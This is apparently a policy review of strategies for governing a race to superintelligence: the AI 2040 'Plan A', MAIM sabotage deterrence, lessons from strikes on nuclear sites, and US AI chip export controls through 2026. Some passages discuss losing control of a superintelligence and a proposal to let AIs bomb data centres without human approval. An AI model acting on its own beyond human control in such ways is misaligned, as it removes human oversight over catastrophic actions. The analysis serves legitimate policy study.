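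The AI 2040 team replies that Krier misrepresents the plan. They propose no central planner and no nationalisation, and they would pause only after AI had become far more capable, which would leave ten extra years for trial and error. They regard the weaker incentive to invent new algorithms as a benefit, since nobody can erase an algorithm once it is known. They also argue that the American government already has most of the powers he fears, such as inspecting data centres, taking control of a company under emergency laws, and blocking the release of a model. Under Plan A, the public and foreign governments would see much of what only Washington can see now.

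Several readers called this reply unfair and said it treated ordinary disagreements as misrepresentations. One argued that a government that uses its existing powers loses political support and may lose in court. This matters because a power that officials seldom dare to use is less dangerous than equipment that is always switched on. One of the authors then accepted that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and called this a genuine downside if it predictably turned out badly.

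Publication gives some protection that Krier overlooks, because outsiders could check the evidence when regulators ban a method. But it doesn't address his main complaint, because citizens can't learn from a company's published algorithms whether the police are reading their conversations.

### Davidson's "dry tinder"

Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A but fears that it would make a breakdown of the deal far more dangerous. He compares it to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wooden towers from which to study the fire. Under the deal, software progress mostly stops from about 2030, but countries keep adding chips. Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI 2040 estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

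| If the deal breaks down in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | An explosion that would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 1× | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100× | 25× | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000× | about 600× | 14 hours |

A cheater could also immediately start using every published algorithm that regulators had banned. Anyone who feared that a rival was about to do this would be tempted to do it first.

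According to Friedman, AI 2040 estimates a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be a little over 6% a year, with an 18% chance of failure in the first three years and a 30% chance in the next seven, when an explosion would be fastest.

Mutually Assured Compute Destruction is supposed to solve this problem, but it would have to work within days or even hours. Davidson mainly doubts that leaders would go through with it. If the United States cheated, fear of retaliation would keep China from destroying American data centres, just as it keeps each side from attacking in a nuclear standoff, because China would then lose its own data centres. The United States could already have copied its best AI elsewhere, so China would sacrifice a large part of its economy without necessarily catching up. To avoid hesitation,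 Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AIs bomb data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck both economies before anyone had checked it.

The *Plan A by AI 2040* reviewer replies that speed may not be the main source of danger. Researchers would know more about alignment in 2033 than in 2030, and neither people nor AIs have to let an explosion run at full speed. This reply is persuasive if alignment research goes well. Davidson's objection is strongest for people who now expect a slow and fairly safe transition, since the deal could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist. It matters less to someone who already thinks extinction is 99% likely, because a faster race could add little to that risk.

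Davidson would prefer to stop building chips and factories and let software improve slowly. Governments could add hardware later if that proved safer, whereas they would find it very hard to scrap thousands of valuable data centres. But AIs that improve through software may be harder to understand than larger AIs that reason in readable text. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware.

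Plan A allows so many chips partly because of the fear of secret projects. A reader asked why governments that could agree to the plan wouldn't simply dismantle the chip industry. An author answered that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage in a world full of data centres, but might give it a large one in a world without them. However, having so many chips also makes a collapse of the deal very dangerous.

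### Restricting ideas as well as data centres

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that limits on data centres can't prevent extinction by themselves, because researchers who can talk freely will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A would require them to publish it. The reader instead wanted to restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearances and make it a crime for them to pass on what they learn. The American government has restricted knowledge of military radar in a similar way since the Second World War.

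Others thought the danger was smaller. One estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute, so a small group couldn't exploit it. In a related discussion, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone asked about a secret project to develop a radically different, brain-like design. The reply was that discoveries that work with far less compute than leading models use have been rare, and that Plan A gives no special reason to expect more of them. Regulators would also ban some dangerous methods and steer companies towards improving AI by using more chips. But a single discovery that needs little compute could still defeat the plan, and publication would make it available to everyone at once.

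An AI 2040 author replied to the first reader that, besides the usual objections to restricting speech, secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI is safe. He was open to a stricter version if there were political will and a way to reduce these drawbacks. The *Plan A by AI 2040* reviewer doubts that the restrictions could stay mild. The scenario includes an alternative, Plan S, in which AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning and progress slows at least tenfold. The reviewer expects this to require massive and intrusive surveillance, much of it by AIs, because the line between permitted and forbidden research would be so unclear.

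Even with secrecy, the two governments would still have the most dangerous knowledge. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, as the reader proposed, both would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm. Each government could then secretly run a superintelligence on a few hidden chips, and inspections of large data centres would no longer reassure the other. The reader accepted this danger and put the probability of human extinction within three years of such a discovery at 95%, even if nobody else had the algorithm. On that view, restricting ideas only gives people more time to find a solution, so governments couldn't say in advance when researchers would be free to publish again.

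## Sabotaging rival AI projects, and what followed strikes on nuclear sites

Plan A would let the United States and China destroy each other's data centres on terms both had accepted. Without a deal, each could still threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect rivals to disable any state's aggressive bid for superintelligence before it succeeds. A state that foresees this has much less reason to try.

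They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not its makers could control it. Its makers might use it to dominate everyone else, or they might lose control of it, which could kill people even in countries that had no part in building it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that promises of peaceful use wouldn't help, since Russia would take no comfort from American assurances.

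Unlike Yudkowsky's pivotal act, MAIM doesn't require anyone to build an AGI first. Governments would use the spies, hackers and weapons they already have. MAIM also seems to restrict little, because states could keep developing AI as long as none of them raced for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the work of designing the next generation of AIs.

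### Why one attack would not be enough

According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a state would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. The early steps give the rival a chance to back down, but they carry little threat unless the attacker is prepared to escalate, so escalation is part of MAIM from the start.

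To keep a conflict from spreading, Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest building data centres far from cities, distinguishing acceptable projects from destabilising ones, and using AI to help with inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Each state would therefore have to leave some of its most valuable machines exposed, as it would under Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

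A government can sabotage a project in time only if it knows what the project is doing, so it has to watch the rival's laboratories and data centres continuously, even in years when it attacks nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is realistic because intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on AI companies, and preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of their job even when little is at stake. That makes MAIM easier to start but invites function creep. An agency with access to a foreign AI company could use it to steal models or trade secrets, and its government could cite MAIM to justify keeping that access.

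Sabotage also has to be repeated, because it mostly delays a project. MIRI points out that developers monitor training closely and can restore a saved version of a model if someone interferes with it. Suppose an attack every six months destroys three months of work. A project that needs three years of work would then take five and a half years, and the attacker would have to succeed ten times. To stop the project, each attack would have to destroy as much work as the developer does between attacks.

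Attacks on the hardware face a similar problem. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. It probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If each attack on a country's AI chips disabled 11% of those still working, it would take about 20 attacks to disable 90% of them, even if the owners replaced none in the meantime. If the owners' computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, they would make up for an 11% loss in less than seven weeks.

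MIRI reports a similar pattern in two series of war games, in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects and both sides continued at a slower pace. MIRI's analyst had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development, but acknowledged that the sample was small.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. Sabotage shows that the attacker is serious and forces the rival to spend money on protection instead of research. If the rival carries on, other states learn that its intentions are hostile and can consider what to do next. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but they concede that sabotage alone may not end one.

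### When to attack

MIRI lists seven conditions that a deterrent has to meet. Among them, the red line (the point at which the attacks begin) has to be visible and clear, the threat has to be believable, and the rival has to stand to lose more than it hopes to gain. If a plan had a 90% chance of meeting each condition, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 48% chance of meeting all seven (0.9⁷).

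MIRI considers the red line the weakest part of MAIM. AIs take over research gradually, so a state can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign government has to judge this from a distance. Jason Ross Arnold likewise argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliably monitoring a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

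Speed is another problem. MIRI fears that a recursion could be over before rivals recognised it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections superintelligence arrives months or years after a recursion starts, which would leave time to attack. They add that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is.

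The comparison is fair only up to a point, because an AI company's switch to fully automated research might leave no outward sign, whereas everyone notices when a power grid goes down. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections will eventually make such changes visible, and that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see. The state might instead have to threaten a rival's harmless AI projects, or targets unrelated to AI, until the rival let inspectors in.

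MIRI would rather draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Both are easier to see, but the threat would cover most advanced AI development, including projects that don't endanger anyone. If MIRI is right that outsiders can't recognise a dangerous project in time, preventing one requires this wider control.

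### Hundreds of targets and two nuclear powers

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that the threat is believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also fears that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise related doubts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They note that the two countries are probably only months apart in AI, so it isn't clear that either could gain a decisive lead.

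Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They also say that many complaints about MAIM are really about the race itself. They argue that states would be tempted to attack a project that threatened their survival even if nobody had named the practice, so it is better to agree on steps and warnings beforehand. This is probably their best argument, but it supports the warnings and inspections more than it supports the attacks.

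More recent work is divided over whether the attacks would happen. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, especially while many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AIs were undergoing an intelligence explosion.

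The threat therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe. MAIM assumes that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Mazarr writes that most reports indicate Chinese experts don't yet see such a moment approaching. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, discusses a RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on preventive attacks, and concludes that a race for advanced AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Explaining the danger to governments may make both restraint and an attack more likely.

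Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that both make their societies harder to harm. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a war. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, without restricting the pace of AI progress.

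These proposals would end the sabotage but keep the surveillance. Mazarr wants as much knowledge as possible about AI programmes in China and elsewhere. He also suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry so that a first strike could not destroy it. Hiding and dispersing them would make MAIM less tempting, but would also make it harder for inspectors to verify a treaty like MIRI's, whose enforcement article allows force as a last resort.

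### Iraq after the Osirak raid

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, since in both cases a state attacks a project before it is finished. Strikes on nuclear sites are therefore useful evidence, but there are few of them. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, lists only three clear cases: the Allied attacks on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, and the Israeli raids on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. She notes that attackers have chosen countries suspected of exploring a nuclear option, not ones about to acquire a bomb, so the record comes from relatively easy targets.

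Osirak was a research reactor near Baghdad. International inspectors visited regularly and French technicians worked there, so Iraq could hardly have diverted much material unnoticed. A 2005 study by the political scientist Dan Reiter, discussed in Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012), found that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. Even if Iraq had evaded detection, it might not have made enough for one bomb until well into the 1990s.

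Iraqi sources support this account. Braut-Hegghammer interviewed scientists who described an effort that was "both directionless and disorganized" before the raid, in her words as quoted by USC Dornsife. She concludes that Iraq wanted the reactor to give its scientists experience they could use later if Iraq obtained a more suitable reactor without inspections.

After the raid, Iraq began a secret weapons programme and gave it far more people and money. Estimates of its size differ:

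| Estimate | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Before the raid (Reiter) | 400 | $400 million |
| After the raid (Reiter) | 7,000 | $10 billion |
| After the raid (Bob Woodward, journalist) | 5,000 | Not given |
| Within six years of the raid (Khidhir Hamza, former Iraqi nuclear scientist) | 12,000 | Not given |

Woodward's figure comes from +972 Magazine's *Don’t believe Bibi* and Hamza's from History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*. The writers may have counted different groups of workers, but even the lowest figure is more than twelve times the number before the raid. Hamza also said Iraqi scientists recovered 25 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium from the rubble.

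The raid did close one route to a bomb. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, said in 1997 that Iraq had turned mainly to enriching uranium, with plutonium a lower priority. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer calls the effects mixed. The attack set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but forced it onto a harder and slower path. Although very inefficient, the programme had brought Iraq to the threshold of being able to build a bomb ten years later, when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the programme.

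The outside world had largely lost sight of the work. Before the raid, inspectors had been visiting the reactor that Israel feared. Afterwards the important work went on in places they didn't visit until Iraq had lost the war. According to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the United Nations inspectors who entered Iraq then were surprised by how extensive the programme was and how close it had come to a bomb.

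Defenders of the raid can answer that Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb anyway, that he would eventually have organised his scientists better whatever Israel did, and that with Osirak intact he might have had two routes to a weapon instead of one. The staff figures show what Iraq did after the raid, but not how much of it Iraq would have done without the raid. It is safer to conclude only that destroying the reactor did not end the danger and gained Israel at most some time.

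### Why Syria was different

Braut-Hegghammer's list, published four years after the raid on Syria, includes no second case. How far a country has progressed may partly explain this. She suggests that a state with only the beginnings of a nuclear industry may find it too expensive to start again and struggle to find a foreign supplier willing to sell sensitive technology. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, and its leaders and scientists have more to lose by giving up.

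If Syria belonged to the first group, one strike could have lasting effects without an occupation or repeated raids. But those effects would last only while nobody sold the country a replacement, so they would still depend on suppliers and spies. Commentators also disagree about how complete the success was. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, writes that the attack delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them, but he offers no evidence.

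The Syrian case is still the best precedent for a narrow intervention. It shows that a strike doesn't always lead to a long bombing campaign, though one case isn't enough to tell whether the strike, the lack of suppliers or something else was the reason.

### Iran from Stuxnet to November 2026

Iran was much further along when Braut-Hegghammer wrote her brief in 2011. It could already produce the material for a bomb, although its leaders did not seem to agree on building one. By then, covert attacks had targeted its scientists and the software that controlled its equipment. She warned that air strikes could persuade Iran's leaders to build a bomb.

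Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign in June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), they destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan. Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, about the Isfahan plant only the day before the campaign began. i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency still hasn't confirmed the plant's exact location.

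EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the IAEA can no longer establish how much enriched uranium Iran has, in what form, or where. The agency's last estimate for the most highly enriched part, enriched up to 60%, was 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025.

Another war began on 28 February 2026, about eight months after the June campaign, and nuclear facilities came under attack again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In October the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran at a UN Security Council meeting to grant immediate access. On 13 November the agency suggested that Iran begin with "incremental steps", as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports.

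By 19 November, inspectors had been kept out of the bombed sites for about seventeen months. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" that day, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, a power station that the strikes had not damaged. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) adds that Iran cited security concerns and an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear programme. In *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says that blaming Iran for the lack of monitoring confuses the victim with the aggressor.

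Whoever is to blame, a government that expects another attack has a reason to keep inspectors out, because their reports could help the attacker choose targets. Without inspections, the attackers know less about what is left to destroy. The strikes did real damage, and enriching uranium is no doubt harder for Iran than it was before June 2025. But how long the strikes delayed Iran depends on a plant that inspectors haven't visited and a stockpile they can't find.

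### What carries over to AI

Braut-Hegghammer's distinction between early and advanced programmes applies quite well to AI. A small country that imports its chips resembles Syria. If somebody destroyed its one large data centre and chipmakers refused to sell it replacements, its government might give up. The United States and China have the researchers, the money and much of the industry needed to start again, so they are more like Iran, except that both have nuclear weapons. MAIM is mainly meant for these two countries, against which a single attack is least likely to be enough.

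Expertise would survive a strike on an AI project even better than it survived the strike on Iraq's reactor. Iraq's scientists lost a reactor that had taken years to build but kept their knowledge. AI researchers could keep both their knowledge and copies of their trained models.

The most important difference may be how hard the alternative route is. Iraq's alternative to plutonium was slower and harder than its original plan, whereas algorithmic progress makes the alternatives in AI easier over time. At the threefold yearly rate that MIRI's treaty team assumes, ten years of progress would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 59,000. A state that lost its large data centres might train the same AI a decade later on machines that could not be detected by satellite. Even much slower progress would make rebuilding easier.

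The effect on the target's resolve is harder to predict. An attack could convince a government that it needs superintelligence to protect itself, as the Osirak raid seems to have strengthened Saddam Hussein's wish for a bomb. AI is also profitable, so companies would want to rebuild even if the military didn't. But leaders who feared that a superintelligence would kill them might be relieved to stop if their rivals stopped too. Braut-Hegghammer recommends addressing a target's security concerns after a strike. For AI, that would mean convincing the target that the attacker wasn't about to build a superintelligence itself.

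AI sites are easier to watch than nuclear ones in one respect. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the leading projects' data centres are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily. Spies and satellites could see a state rebuild at full scale even if it expelled every inspector. They would have more trouble seeing what the computers were doing, or finding a smaller project that used better algorithms.

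Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will lead states to open their data centres to inspectors, so what happened to inspections in Iraq and Iran should worry them most. Inspectors had less access where it mattered after the attacks. A threat may work better than an attack, and two equal powers could offer each other inspections, which Israel and Iraq never did. But once a state had carried out the threat, it would probably know less about its targets than before and have to rely on espionage and further strikes.

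## US controls on AI chips from 2022 to 2026

A government can also slow a rival's AI projects without sabotage or espionage by blocking chip sales to it. The United States has done this to China since October 2022. Its export controls come closer than any other measure in force to controlling a chokepoint, because a handful of companies produce the best AI chips and nearly all of them rely on American technology. American officials introduced the controls as a limited measure, but have since widened them, suspended parts of them, sold exceptions and widened them again.

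### The October 2022 rule

The controls come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS announced "a series of targeted updates" to keep China from buying or making certain high-end chips with military uses. It said China used such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses.

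Exporters now needed a licence to send advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts or chipmaking equipment to China. BIS would normally refuse licences to equip advanced Chinese-owned factories, and Americans needed permission to help any advanced factory in China. The rule also covered some chips made in foreign factories, so companies outside the United States needed American permission too. It had no end date and didn't specify conditions for lifting the controls.

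Lawyers described the rule in stronger terms than "targeted". Gibson Dunn's *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022) called the result "an effective embargo", and Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) described a new policy of "technology containment". Both descriptions are fair because, although the rule covered few products, it left Chinese buyers very little within that range.

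The controls were also meant to do more than keep chips from China's military. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Because a lead has to be maintained, officials who want one never reach a point where the controls have succeeded. They can also justify loosening the controls, since a country can sell older chips and stay ahead.

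### Chips designed to fit under the limit

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The 2022 rule applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. A chip below either threshold needed no licence under this test. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions of its best chips with the same processing performance but slower connections.

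| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Over both 2022 limits |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Under the 2022 connection limit |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Under the 2022 connection limit |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Built to fit the 2023 limits |

The H800's total processing performance (TPP) was more than three times the rule's threshold, but Nvidia could sell it freely because its chip-to-chip connections were a third slower than the limit.

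BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* explains. It also began to limit performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* says this was to keep buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". Without the density limit, a buyer could have replaced one chip with a TPP of 4,800 with three chips of 1,600 each. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 now needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. To stay below that density, a designer had to spread the same performance over more than 270 square millimetres of silicon, which costs more.

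This is a clear case of required growth. Nvidia's public specifications show that, without the revision, China could have kept buying chips as powerful as those the rule was meant to block. A senior official told reporters that the updates were "really focused" on closing loopholes, Export Compliance Daily reported.

The revision also extended BIS's licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop purchases through intermediaries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Sellers of some chips just below the limits had to notify the government, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Chips within the limits might still face restrictions later if they were found to "contravene the original intention of the rule". The new test also covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia made a slower version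 for China, with a TPP of about 4,700.

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, had a TPP about 1% below 2,400, the threshold for further limits. It was much weaker than the H800 for training AIs, but its fast memory made it good at running them. BIS already restricted exports of more powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. In December 2024, it also restricted exports of fast memory, which Chinese companies needed for their own AI chips, and added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers.

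### Worldwide licensing and its withdrawal

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Eighteen close allies would have received generous exemptions. Most other countries would each have been limited to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, until the end of 2027. The rule also covered the weights of the largest models (the numbers that make up a trained AI), unless their developers had published them.

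After protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The rule was not formally repealed until November 2026, and BIS confirmed in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it had never enforced it.

Worldwide licensing had a technical justification, because if a chip can be sold anywhere except China, one dishonest buyer is enough to get it there. But a quota for every country is a burdensome way to catch such buyers, and it would also have given Washington influence over how much AI computing most of the world could have. The protests suggest that a government can be unable to sustain expanded controls even when it finds them useful for enforcement.

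### Sales for a share of the revenue

In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by organisations on its lists. Those organisations could otherwise buy through subsidiaries, so this was again required growth. The rule lasted about six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year in November, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Organisations on the lists can again buy through subsidiaries, and officials allowed this in return for a concession unrelated to AI.

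President Trump loosened the controls further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. A smaller deal that summer had let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. The H200 has the same processing performance as an H100 and faster memory. FDD, a research institute in Washington that favours strict controls, called the H200 arrangement "pay-to-play". Its *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) points out that the Justice Department had just arrested two businessmen in a case about smuggling H200s and other chips to China.

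The revenue share is the clearest case of function creep in the US controls. It doesn't keep any chips from the Chinese military, and it gives the government a reason to approve sales. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). If they bought all 750,000 at $30,000 each, the government's share would be about $5.6 billion. That many H200s would also equal more than five times what Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

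The sales may still serve the original aim. A complete ban gives Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips, and domestic chips already made up more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025. Limited sales of older chips might keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. But critics at the Center for a New American Security warned that large sales could narrow the technological gap. The Chinese government also seems to have doubted that the deal was good for China. Nvidia had delivered no H200s under the approvals by late May.

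### More conditions on fewer forbidden chips

BIS put the new policy into effect in January 2026. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that BIS would now consider licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The best eligible chip, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900, so this time the government had set the TPP limit to fit the chip.

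In exchange, sellers had to meet conditions that earlier rules had lacked. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists several, which Alexander uses to argue that such rules attract little notice:

- Chipmakers have to identify their customers, and show that those customers identify theirs.
- They have to certify the physical security of the places where the chips will go.
- An independent laboratory has to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claims.
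- Customers have to promise not to disclose the weights of any AI they train on the chips without informing the American government.

Shipments to China also could not exceed half of a product's American sales. The controls therefore covered less but became more intrusive. Officials need much of this checking if they want to allow sales to Chinese companies but not to the Chinese military. It may not be enough, because BIS has trouble verifying what happens to chips once they are in China.

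The US almost adopted a broader system. In March 2026 reporters obtained a draft BIS rule that would have sorted buyers worldwide by the number of chips they wanted, counted in units of Nvidia's GB300. Orders below 1,000 would have been conditionally exempt, and larger ones would probably have needed prior approval. For orders above 200,000, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to make "matching investment" in American AI.

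The first two tiers might have prevented smuggling, because without them a reseller might order chips for a shell company. The investment requirement had nothing to do with smuggling. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help keep chips from the wrong buyers, but he feared that officials wanted to use its worldwide licences as leverage over allies. The Trump administration withdrew the draft eight days after it leaked and three days later launched a programme to promote exports of American AI.

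### Locating a chip and finding its user

In May 2025, members of both houses of Congress introduced versions of a Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for controlled chips. A trusted server could do this by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was not in mainland China, which is farther away than that. The check reveals nothing about what the chip is computing, so it is much less intrusive than inspecting a data centre. But the same system could let American officials track every controlled chip in an allied country, and they would be strongly tempted to use it for other purposes.

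Location checks would not have closed the largest remaining gap, which is that a Chinese company can rent chips that never leave Singapore. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

BIS changed course with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or some twenty other countries. This applies wherever the data centre is and whoever owns it. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,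 where BIS sees a high risk of resale to China, but it exempts American companies there that meet reporting requirements.

BIS calls this "a logical extension of existing controls", and the evidence largely supports this description. More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, that would be a million chips. But the figure counts chips inside China, so it is stronger evidence for the licences for the five countries than for the limits on renting.

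Politics affected the rule's timing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just stepped down. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the scandal drew attention to about $12 billion in deals with a company called Megaspeed, and some of the chips involved may have gone to China. BIS issued the rule without prior public comment.

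A significant volume means a TPP of more than 12 million at one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, which would take about five months at full speed to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Each approved buyer of H200s may install about a hundred times as many chips in its own data centres in China.

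A Chinese company could get around the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of fourteen separate sites, for a total of almost 10,000. If it connected them for one training run, they would count as linked, but somebody would have to notice the connection. Algorithmic progress also weakens the limit. At the threefold yearly rate that MIRI's treaty team assumes, nine H100s could do four years from now what 760 can do today. To keep the same capability out of reach, BIS would have to regulate very small rentals.

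The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. As with treaty exemptions for biology or medicine, somebody has to check that an exempt customer isn't training something else. The control also applies after a chip is sold. An owner who bought chips lawfully and later starts renting them to Chinese companies may then need a licence, even if the owner took no part in the original export.

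### From chips to models

The United States first tried to control models formally, through the Diffusion Rule's provision on model weights, but the November 2026 rule deleted that provision and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule. By then officials had found a less formal method. According to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), they had used export-control powers to set up a "de-facto licensing regime", under which they decided which American models the public could use, which were limited to approved users, and which nobody could use.

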